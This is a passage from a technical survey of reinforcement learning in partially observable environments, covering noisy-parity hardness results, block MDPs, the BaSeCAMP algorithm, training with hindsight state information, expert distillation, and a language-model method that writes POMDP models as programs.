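For ten labels, this is about 50.0008%. Elimination adds up far more than ten labels when n is large, so its results are no better than coin tosses.

The examples still contain the answer. The true set agrees with two thirds of the labels on average, and every other set with half. Hoeffding's inequality shows how many examples are enough to pick out the true set with 95% confidence:

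| Bits | Examples | Sets to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1,200 | about a million |
| 40 | about 2,200 | about 10¹² |
| 100 | about 5,200 | about 10³⁰ |

The number of examples needed grows in proportion to n, but the obvious way of using them takes time 2ⁿ. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes the best known improvement, from 2003. This method divides the positions into about ½ log n blocks and works in rounds, adding up only examples that agree on a whole block so that the block cancels. After all the rounds, each result combines only about √n labels, and a majority vote over many results recovers the signal. But examples that agree on a whole block are rare, so the method needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and a similar amount of time. A variant from 2005 needs only slightly more than n examples but takes time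 2^(O(n/log log n)).

### A parity inside a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions. The state changes by itself, and an observer sees only the observations. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, explain how four hidden states are enough to encode the puzzle. The four states at step i are the possible combinations of the current bit and the parity so far. At each step, the environment draws a new random bit and shows it. If that position is in the secret set, the environment also adds the bit to the parity. After n steps, it shows the final parity with noise.

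Each run of this model produces one noisy example. An algorithm that learned in polynomial time to predict the model's observations would therefore solve the parity puzzle in polynomial time.

The construction depends on transitions that lose information. The next state depends on the running parity but not on the previous bit, so two pairs of states have identical transition probabilities. Every transition matrix has rank two and determinant zero. Mossel and Roch prove that hidden Markov models are learnable in polynomial time if no state is too rare and the transition and observation matrices, all assumed to be square, have determinants of at least 1/n^c in absolute value for some constant c. If noisy parity is hard, the condition on the determinants can't be much weaker. Mixing a tiny probability of staying in the same state into each transition makes the determinants positive but barely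 changes the observations.

A good policy can be easy to find even when the model is hard to learn. Suppose the room in the tiger problem also contains a screen showing noisy parity examples. Learning the complete model would require finding the secret set. But the best plan is still to listen twice and open a door if the readings agree, and an agent can learn this plan while ignoring the screen. A proof that good policies are hard to find therefore needs a problem in which the reward depends on the parity.

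### When acting well means predicting the parity

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2023), in *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, write down such a problem, which they credit to Sitan Chen, Frederic Koehler, Morris Yau and Moitra. It is a block MDP with two steps and two actions:

1. The agent sees a random string x of n bits. The hidden state is the parity of x on a secret set.
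2. The agent chooses 0 or 1 as its guess of the parity.
3. A correct guess leads to a state with reward 1 with probability 2/3, and a wrong guess does so with probability 1/3. Otherwise the reward is 0.

The best policy has a value of 2/3, and guessing at random has a value of 1/2. A policy that guesses the parity correctly with probability q has a value of (1 + q)/3, so any policy with a value above 1/2 predicts the parity better than chance.

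Anyone with noisy parity examples can run this environment without knowing the secret set. They show the agent the string from an example, wait for its guess, and give the reward if the guess equals the noisy label. Since the label is right two thirds of the time, the rewards have the correct probabilities. An algorithm that quickly learned a good policy could therefore solve noisy parity just as quickly. If noisy parity takes time exp(n^c) for some c > 0, so does learning this block MDP to within any fixed error below 1/6.

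The obstacle is computing time, not the number of episodes. An agent that guesses at random obtains one noisy example from each episode, which is its guess if it received the reward and the opposite otherwise. With 100 bits, about 5,200 episodes are enough to identify the secret set if the agent has time to compare 10³⁰ candidates.

This environment has more than 2ⁿ observations, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in O would not be fast. The same gap exists with only two observations and a few hidden states if the environment shows the string one bit per step, as in the hidden Markov model, and the agent guesses at the end. Planning is trivial because an agent that knows the secret set can act optimally by tracking one running parity. Learning takes few episodes, but no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

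Restricting how observations encode the state can reduce the computing time. Golowich and colleagues consider block MDPs in which a decision tree with s leaves determines the hidden state by checking only log s of the observation's n bits. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in s, A, H, 1/ε and log n, and its running time grows as a power of n^(log s). The best earlier running time was n^(O(s)). With 100 bits and eight leaves, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants in the exponents, the two running times are 10⁶ and 10¹⁶. Such a tree can't compute a parity of many bits, because changing any one of them changes the answer.

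### Making prediction free

The parity environment is hard to learn only because prediction in it is hard. In practice, neural networks predict accurately in many tasks for which no theorem guarantees success. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore ask in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* whether learning in block MDPs becomes easy for an agent that can already predict well.

One approach is to give the agent a regression oracle, a subroutine whose computing time is not counted. The agent supplies observations, each with a label of 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 may depend only on the hidden state behind the observation. The oracle returns a function that predicts this probability for new observations with a mean squared error of at most ε. In the parity environment, the agent needs only this oracle. The agent can guess 1 in every episode and use the rewards as labels. The predicted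 reward is then close to 2/3 for strings with parity 1 and close to 1/3 for the others.

When a task takes many steps, the agent may have no useful labels to give the oracle. For example, an environment might draw a fresh hidden bit at each of 20 steps, include it in the observation in encrypted form, and give a reward only if the agent's action matches the bit every time. An agent that can decrypt the observations always gets the reward. Any fixed sequence of actions gets the reward about once in a million episodes, and all such sequences lead to hidden states with the same frequencies, so comparing their results gives the agent nothing to predict. The agent could label observations with the hidden bits if it could read them, but it needs the oracle to learn to read them.

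Golowich and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm that relies on the oracle can learn in every environment with this property. Let N be the product of H, A, the number of hidden states and the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. For some constant c > 0, the agent needs either at least 2^(N^c) time or an oracle whose error is at most 2^(−N^c). The proof assumes that strong pseudorandom permutations exist, which are scrambling methods that no reasonably fast algorithm can distinguish from random shuffling. Existing algorithms for block MDPs avoid this result by using more powerful oracles. Some choose the labels as well as the predictor, and another makes predictions from the hidden states at two different steps.

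In that proof, regression is as hard as learning a policy for an agent without the oracle. A second theorem separates the two tasks by their actual computing time. It concerns reward-free exploration, in which the agent must find a set of policies that reach every hidden state about as often as possible. The idea is visible in an example with two steps and a hidden bit b. Each observation contains a random string u, an encrypted copy of b, and a noisy value of

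(parity of u on a secret set) + b.

The noisy value is right with probability ½ + δ, for a small δ. The agent's action, 0 or 1, is added to the hidden bit. To make the bit 0 at the second step, the agent has to work out what it was at the first.

In regression, each observation comes with a label that equals b with probability ½ + η. Adding the label to the noisy value cancels b and leaves the parity of u, which is correct with probability ½ + 2δη. An exploring agent has no labels, but it can cancel b by adding the two observations from the same episode. Both values are very noisy, so the result is correct only with probability ½ + 2δ².

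For δ = 0.01 and η = 0.4, these probabilities are 50.8% and 50.02%. Telling the first apart from 50% takes on the order of 16,000 examples, and the second takes on the order of 25 million. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed for noisy parity grows faster than any power of 1/δ when δ is very small. Under this assumption, replacing δ by δ² increases the time by more than any fixed polynomial factor.

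In the example, random actions reach each hidden state half the time, so exploration is hard only if the agent has to reach a chosen state almost every time. Golowich and colleagues extend the construction to longer episodes, in which random actions explore badly. For any constant C, they obtain a family of block MDPs in which reward-free exploration takes at least N^C times as long as regression. Here, regression is limited to data that some policy could collect in one of these environments.

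### Deterministic hidden dynamics

The oracle is enough when the hidden state changes deterministically. An agent can then play two fixed action sequences many times and use the oracle to predict which one produced a given final observation. The oracle's predictor can tell the sequences apart if they lead to different hidden states, and otherwise no predictor does better than chance. The agent therefore needs to keep only one sequence for each hidden state at each step, even though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

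When the number of observations is small, the agent can compare frequencies and needs no oracle. Jin and colleagues' algorithm for deterministic POMDPs does this, and both its computing time and its number of episodes are polynomial as long as any two states have clearly different observation distributions. The agent builds up a map one step at a time:

1. It keeps a list of the states found at the current step, with one sequence of actions that leads to each.
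2. It extends every sequence by every possible action and repeats each extended sequence many times, recording how often each observation follows.
3. If the frequencies are close to those of a state already found at the next step, it records a transition to that state. Otherwise, it adds a new state to the list.

Once the map is complete, the agent can work out its hidden state from its own actions, so the observations add no information about where it is. It finds the best sequence of actions by working backwards from the last step.

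The lamp, which shows red with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the three states, meets this condition. With four actions and 20 steps, the agent has at most 19 × 3 × 4 = 228 extended sequences to test. If it repeats each one 400 times, the probability that every observed frequency is within 0.1 of the true probability is above 98%. Two estimates for the same state then differ by at most 0.2, and estimates for different states differ by at least 0.2. The tests take about 91,000 episodes in total, while there are about 3 × 10¹¹ possible sequences of 19 actions.

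Averaging doesn't help in the parity environments. New random bits determine the hidden state in every episode, so repeating the actions doesn't give another observation of the same hidden state.

### Learning observable POMDPs in quasi-polynomial time

When transitions are random and the sensor is γ-observable, an agent can rely on recent history because the effect of older history fades. BaSeCAMP (Barycentric Spanner policy Cover with Approximate MDP), a 2022 learning algorithm by Golowich and colleagues, treats the last L actions and observations as the state of an ordinary MDP. The planner for observable POMDPs computes this MDP's transition probabilities from the model, while BaSeCAMP has to estimate them.

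To estimate what follows a window that ends at step h, the agent follows an exploratory policy until the window begins and then takes random actions. It counts how often each observation follows each combination of window and action. If a combination has occurred too rarely, it leads in the estimated MDP to a sink state, where the agent stays for the rest of the episode.

The estimates are reliable only if the exploratory policy reaches every reachable hidden state reasonably often. The agent can't check this directly, and seeing every observation isn't enough, since a single state may produce all of them. BaSeCAMP uses distributions of observations instead. At each step, it finds a barycentric spanner, a set of O policies such that the observation distribution of any other policy is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights between −2 and 2.

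In a γ-observable POMDP, the same weights must apply to the hidden states, because two different state distributions never produce the same observation distribution. Suppose that some policy reaches a state with probability p, and the spanner policies reach it with probabilities p₁, …, p_O. Then

p = c₁p₁ + … + c_O p_O ≤ 2(p₁ + … + p_O),

so choosing one of the O policies at random reaches the state with probability at least p/(2O). If p is 0.5 and there are ten observations, this is 0.025. (The estimated MDP is not exact, and for it Golowich and colleagues prove a weaker bound with 4O² in place of 2O.)

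For example, suppose that one policy always leads to the left room, where the sensor reports "left" 85% of the time, and another always leads to the right room, where it reports "left" 15% of the time. If a third policy produces "left" half the time, its readings are an equal mixture of the other two policies' readings, so it must reach each room half the time. The agent can find these weights from the frequencies of the readings alone, without knowing how accurate the sensor is or which room is which.

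To find a spanner, the agent solves on the order of O² log O planning problems in the estimated MDP. Each problem has a reward that depends on the observation at one step, so the agent can solve it by ordinary backward computation. Solving these problems replaces OMLE's search over all plausible models.

The estimated MDP may be wrong about states that the agent has hardly ever reached, and errors at early steps could grow exponentially if the agent built the MDP once from the first step to the last. BaSeCAMP therefore goes back and repeats the whole procedure:

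1. Estimate the window MDP by using a mixture of all the exploratory policies found so far.
2. Find a spanner for every step of the estimated MDP, and add its policies to the mixture.
3. After a number of rounds of order SH, compute the best policy for each of the estimated MDPs. Run each of these policies in fresh episodes and return the one with the highest average reward.

In each round, either the estimated MDP is accurate enough for every policy, or the new policies reach some hidden state at a step when the old mixture rarely reached it. There are only SH combinations of state and step, so at least one of slightly more than SH rounds must produce an accurate MDP. With ten states and 20 steps, that is about 200 rounds. The agent never learns which round it was, so it must test all the resulting policies.

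With probability at least 1 − δ, BaSeCAMP finds an ε-optimal policy using at most

(OA)^(CL) · log(1/δ)

episodes, and the same bound applies to its computing time. Here C is a constant and

L = min{log(HSO/(εγ))/γ⁴, log²(HSO/(εγ))/γ²}.

For a fixed γ, BaSeCAMP's computing time and number of episodes are both quasi-polynomial. OMLE needs only polynomially many episodes for these problems, so BaSeCAMP uses more data in exchange for a bound on computing time. It needs the extra data because it estimates probabilities separately for each of the (OA)^L windows. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can run in quasi-polynomial time with only polynomially many episodes.

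As with the planning algorithms, the bound is far too large to be useful for problems of ordinary size. With ten states, ten observations, four actions, 20 steps, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, L is about 43 even before multiplying by C. That gives about 10⁶⁸ windows, far more than the roughly 10³² complete histories of a 20-step episode.

### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

When Golowich and colleagues published BaSeCAMP, they described its running time as optimal up to polynomial factors in the exponent. Their argument relied on the lower bound for planning in observable POMDPs, which assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a deterministic algorithm and a proof in the proof checker Lean. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation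 of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared within a month.

All the lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore now unsupported, including those for decodable POMDPs and separated latent MDPs. This doesn't provide a faster planner or learner, and the reductions behind the bounds still show what a faster planner would imply. In the construction for observable POMDPs, a formula with n variables becomes a POMDP of size about e^(2√(γn)), so for a fixed γ, a polynomial-time planner would solve 3SAT in time 2^(O(√n)). That is much faster than the 2^(n/log n) that would be enough to refute the hypothesis. Polynomial-time planning for observable POMDPs would still have remarkable consequences, but the hypothesis no longer rules out smaller improvements to the quasi-polynomial exponent.

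The new algorithms make no difference to problems that a computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search whenever the formula has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Exact planning is PSPACE-complete, and finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, whether or not the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds.

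Nobody has yet refuted or proved the assumption that noisy parity is hard, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Subexponential algorithms for noisy parity have existed since 2003, so a subexponential algorithm for 3SAT doesn't contradict the assumption. The 2023 reduction only requires the time to grow as exp(n^c) for some positive c. In late September 2026, Kothari and colleagues still described the algorithms from 2003 and 2005 as the best known, and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026), published in October, gives the same 2^(O(n/log n)) running time for noise at a fixed rate. The separation between exploration and regression relies on a less standard version of the assumption, in which the labels are barely better than chance.

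## Extra information during training

Robots often learn in a simulator, which must track every position and speed to run, but the finished robot may have only a camera. Its designers can let the learning algorithm use the hidden state during training, as long as the resulting policy works without it.

### States disclosed after the episode

*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that acts from observations alone during each episode and afterwards receives the list of states it passed through. In some problems, these states become available afterwards even without a simulator. For example, a job's running time is unknown when a data centre's scheduler assigns the job to a server, but it can be measured once the job finishes.

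On the combination lock, late disclosure is as good as seeing the state throughout. After a failed episode, the list of states shows the step at which the agent left the good state. Every earlier action was right and the action at that step was wrong. Because only two actions are available, each failure teaches the agent at least one more action of the combination. It therefore opens the 20-action lock within 21 episodes, just as it would with a visible state. The exponential lower bound doesn't apply because it relied on all failed episodes looking the same, and the list distinguishes them.

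Lee and colleagues' algorithm, HOP-B (hindsight optimism with bonus), counts visits to the disclosed states much as UCBVI does, but it estimates Z as well as T. It therefore adds a second bonus for states the agent has rarely visited, since it doesn't yet know what observations they produce. It then plans in the estimated POMDP and plays the resulting history-dependent policy. Apart from logarithms and lower-order terms, it needs

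(SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε² episodes.

The bound contains no α or γ, so it holds even if the sensor is blank.

The SO term arises because the agent has to act on observations. Lee and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of SO/ε² episodes in the worst case. In their construction, the agent lands at random in one of two states that require different actions, and each observation is slightly more likely in one state than in the other. The agent has to learn which state makes each observation more likely, because its final policy depends on it. Chen and colleagues' lower bound for revealing POMDPs contains only √O, because there the agent only has to detect that some pattern exists. Lee and colleagues' argument also applies if the agent sees each state immediately during training.

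Revealing the hidden states during training doesn't make planning easier. HOP-B calls a POMDP planner in every round, and planning is PSPACE-hard in general. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* that a good sensor may not solve this problem. Early estimates of Z are based on few visits, so the estimated POMDP may not be observable even if the true one is.

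### Several readings of the same state

*Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where, after each episode, the agent receives k − 1 further observations of each state it visited, but not the state itself. This models situations such as a computer game, where a player can reload a saved position and look at it again.

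This doesn't help with the combination lock. Its good and bad states produce the same blank reading before the last step, so the agent still needs on the order of A^(H−1) samples for any k. But extra readings help if the total absolute difference between any two states' observation distributions is at least α. The lamp that shows red with probability 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 meets this condition with α = 0.8, although it isn't single-step revealing. With 100 readings per visit, the agent can assume that two visits were to the same state if their fractions of red differ by at most 0.2. For any pair of visits, this is right more than 99% of the time.

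Guo and colleagues' algorithm uses such comparisons to sort all the visits into groups, one for each hidden state, and then proceeds much like HOP-B. The number of readings it needs per visit is of order

k = √O/α² + O^(2/3)/α^(4/3),

and the total number of samples, counting every reading, is of order (SO + SAk)/ε², times a polynomial in H and logarithms. With 100 possible observations and α = 0.1, k is about 1,500 before constants. The finished policy gets only one reading per step, so the algorithm also needs a POMDP planner.

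### Disclosing only part of the state

Sometimes the agent can look at part of the state while it acts. A radio transmitter, for example, may have time to test only some of its channels before choosing one. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) describes the state as a list of d components. At each step the agent chooses fewer than d of them to inspect, sees their exact values, and then acts on one of those it inspected.

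In the worst case, seeing part of the hidden state is no better than seeing none of it. Shi and colleagues prove that some problems still require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² episodes, even if the agent may inspect all components but one. They use a combination lock whose inspectable components look the same in the good and bad states. Such a lock can use ten random bits whose sum is even in the good state and odd in the bad one. Any nine of them are independent coin tosses in either state. If the environment draws new bits at every step, the agent also learns nothing by inspecting different bits at different times.

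Shi and colleagues identify two kinds of problem that escape this bound, and they give algorithms for both with regret of order √K over K episodes:

- **A noisy reading of the rest.** Whichever components the agent inspects, it also receives an observation that is α-revealing about the others. With ten channels that are each busy or idle, there are 1,024 combinations. If the agent inspects seven channels, the noisy reading only has to separate the remaining eight combinations. Inspecting more components therefore reduces the bound, although the cost of learning the transitions still depends on the full number of states.
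- **Independent components.** Each component changes independently of the others, given the action, and the agent adapts its choice of what to inspect only in restricted ways. It then needs no extra reading. The lock with ten bits violates this condition because the bits must have an even or odd sum.

The first kind becomes a 2-step revealing POMDP if choosing what to inspect counts as an action. Chen and colleagues showed that regret in revealing POMDPs can grow as K^(2/3), because the agent may have to give up reward to get information. But in the first kind, every choice of what to inspect is informative, so the agent can learn while it plays its best policy.

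### Copying an expert that sees the state

Robotics researchers often use the hidden state in a simpler way, called expert distillation. They first train an expert policy with access to the state, which makes this step an ordinary MDP problem. They then train a student policy to take the same actions using only observations.

Copying an expert that sees the hidden state can fail completely in the tiger problem. The expert sees the tiger and opens the other door at once, so a student that copies it never learns to listen. The student opens a door at random, for an average reward of −45, whereas the best three-action plan has a value of about 2.7. More training data wouldn't help, because the expert never demonstrates how to gather information.

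Copying can also fail when there is no information to gather. Cai and colleagues construct one-step problems with two states, two observations and two actions in which the student stays below the best policy even with unlimited data. With γ = 0.7, the loss can approach 0.075 when the largest possible reward is 1. The expert's actions show which action is best in each state, but not how much reward a student that is unsure of the state would lose by choosing the wrong one.

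Cai and colleagues also give a condition under which copying works. The first observation must determine the first state, and each later state must be determined by the previous state, the last action and the new observation together. The student can then learn a table of these updates from the disclosed states, use it to keep track of the state, and do what the expert would do. This takes polynomially many episodes and polynomial time. The condition covers block MDPs and all problems with a fixed starting state and deterministic transitions, including the lock. It also covers window-decodable problems with windows of any length, whereas an agent that never sees the state can need a number of episodes exponential in the window length.

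Seeing the hidden states during training can also remove a computational obstacle. In the noisy parity environment where the agent sees the string one bit per step, the hidden state includes the running parity. If the parity changes when the new bit is 1, that bit's position belongs to the secret set. With 100 bits, 14 episodes give the agent a better than 99% chance of seeing a 1 at every position, and so being able to identify the whole set. Without the states, no known method finds the set in polynomial time.

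Asymmetric actor-critic methods use the state during training without needing an expert to copy. The policy, or actor, receives only the history. The critic, which estimates future reward, can also receive the state because it isn't needed after training. It still needs the history, since the policy's later actions depend on it. For γ-observable problems, Cai and colleagues develop a version that averages the critic's estimates over an approximate belief. It runs in quasi-polynomial time but needs only polynomially many episodes, while BaSeCAMP, which never uses the state, needs quasi-polynomially many. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy updates remain unbiased if the critic receives any state-dependent signal in place of the full state. In their experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as the full state or better.

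### Copying compared with learning from observations

In many robotics tasks, each camera image shows most of the state, so less is hidden than in the tiger problem. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines when copying an expert works better in such tasks than ordinary reinforcement learning on the last L images. In its theoretical model, each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and is otherwise arbitrary.

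Reinforcement learning on recent observations works if old history fades quickly. Song and colleagues prove that the average difference between the true belief and one based on the last L steps is at most

2√S · (8δ)^(L/2).

With 100 states and δ = 0.01, six steps reduce this to about 0.01. This is far more useful than the general bound for observable POMDPs.

Copying instead requires that the student can nearly always identify the state. If the transitions are deterministic, each new observation adds evidence and the transitions add no new uncertainty, so the student is very uncertain about the state only during the first few steps. When the total reward is at most 1, the student's loss compared with the expert is at most of order δ, plus H times the expression above.

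If the transitions are random, the doubt may never go away. Suppose the environment draws a new state at every step, and the expert takes a different action in each state. Earlier observations are useless, and at each step the student has a chance of order δ of acting differently from the expert. If that chance is 1%, the student departs from the expert at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes, however long its memory is. For reinforcement learning, this problem is a series of separate one-step problems. However, the theorem measures how closely the student can follow the expert, not how much reward it loses compared with the best policy that doesn't see the state.

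Song and colleagues tested these ideas on three simulated tasks with camera images: a running two-legged walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. They trained students in two ways. In behaviour cloning, the student learns from recordings of the expert. In DAgger, the student acts, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. The reinforcement learner trained for 50,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times.

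Without added randomness, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning performed comparably only on the walker. Song and colleagues then added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the policies two, three or four images. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. More images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

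When the task had a noise level of 0.2, students that copied certain experts trained with more noise did better than students that copied the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the task had no noise. Song and colleagues suggest that noisy training makes an expert act more consistently across similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses those states.

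The experiments agree with the theory only roughly. When Song and colleagues used neural networks to estimate how quickly old images become irrelevant, the dog task had the largest error of the three, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best result on that task. The noise was also artificial, and none of the tasks required the agent to gather information deliberately.

### A language model that proposes the POMDP

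An agent can also start with general knowledge about how environments work. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, have a language model write the POMDP as a computer program. Their method, Pinductor, never sees the hidden states:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, a list of the variables that make up states and observations, and ten recorded episodes. It writes code for the starting distribution, transitions, observations and rewards.
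2. A particle filter, which represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, runs each program on the recordings and scores how well it predicts the observations.
3. The language model receives the score and examples of wrong predictions, and revises the code. This repeats for several rounds.
4. A planner uses one of the best programs to act, and the new episodes lead to further revisions.

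Pinductor played three episodes of its own, while the reinforcement learning methods DreamerV3 and PPO-GRU played 1,000. On five small grid worlds, a block-stacking task and three levels of Minesweeper, Pinductor did about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of the environment. Pinductor did better on the grid world with lava and on easy Minesweeper, worse on two other grid worlds, and was within 0.06 in average reward on the rest. It beat PPO-GRU, which trains a policy with a recurrent memory, on every task but one.

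The ratio of 1,000 to three overstates the difference in experience, because every method also received the ten recordings. The totals are 1,010 and 13 episodes, a ratio of about 78 to 1. Six and colleagues chose the recordings by hand to cover the informative parts of each task, so they had already done some of the exploration.

The language model's knowledge wasn't enough without the data. A program written from a single request won 8% of episodes in the lava world and 5% in a four-room world, while the full method won 83% and 80%. Six and colleagues also compared Pinductor with a similar method that is given the hidden states during training. Both won 67% of episodes on easy Minesweeper, but on block-stacking Pinductor won 60% and the other method won 100%.

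Pinductor failed on medium and hard Minesweeper. The true model also failed with the same filter and planner, so better learning alone wouldn't have helped. Pinductor did poorly in early tests on CartPole, whose observations are continuous. Someone also has to list the variables and write a rule for how similar two observations are. The results also vary considerably. When Six and colleagues sent the same block-stacking request 50 times, only 36% of the programs were exactly right.

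### Why the lower bounds still hold

The lower bound for the lock assumes that all A^(H−1) combinations are equally likely. If some are more likely than others, the chance of opening the lock within T episodes is at most the total probability of the T most likely combinations. If a task description narrows the 2²⁰ combinations down to 1,000 equally likely ones, the agent needs 500 episodes for an even chance of opening the lock, instead of 524,288. A recording of one successful episode would give it the whole combination. But if someone chose the combination at random and gave no hints, a language model would need as many episodes as any other learner.

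Six and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Pinductor did worse when they withheld information about what the parts of the environment meant. It had difficulty with block-stacking partly because the recordings didn't establish how the gripper behaves at the end of the row, and Pinductor didn't reliably correct its guess during its own three episodes.
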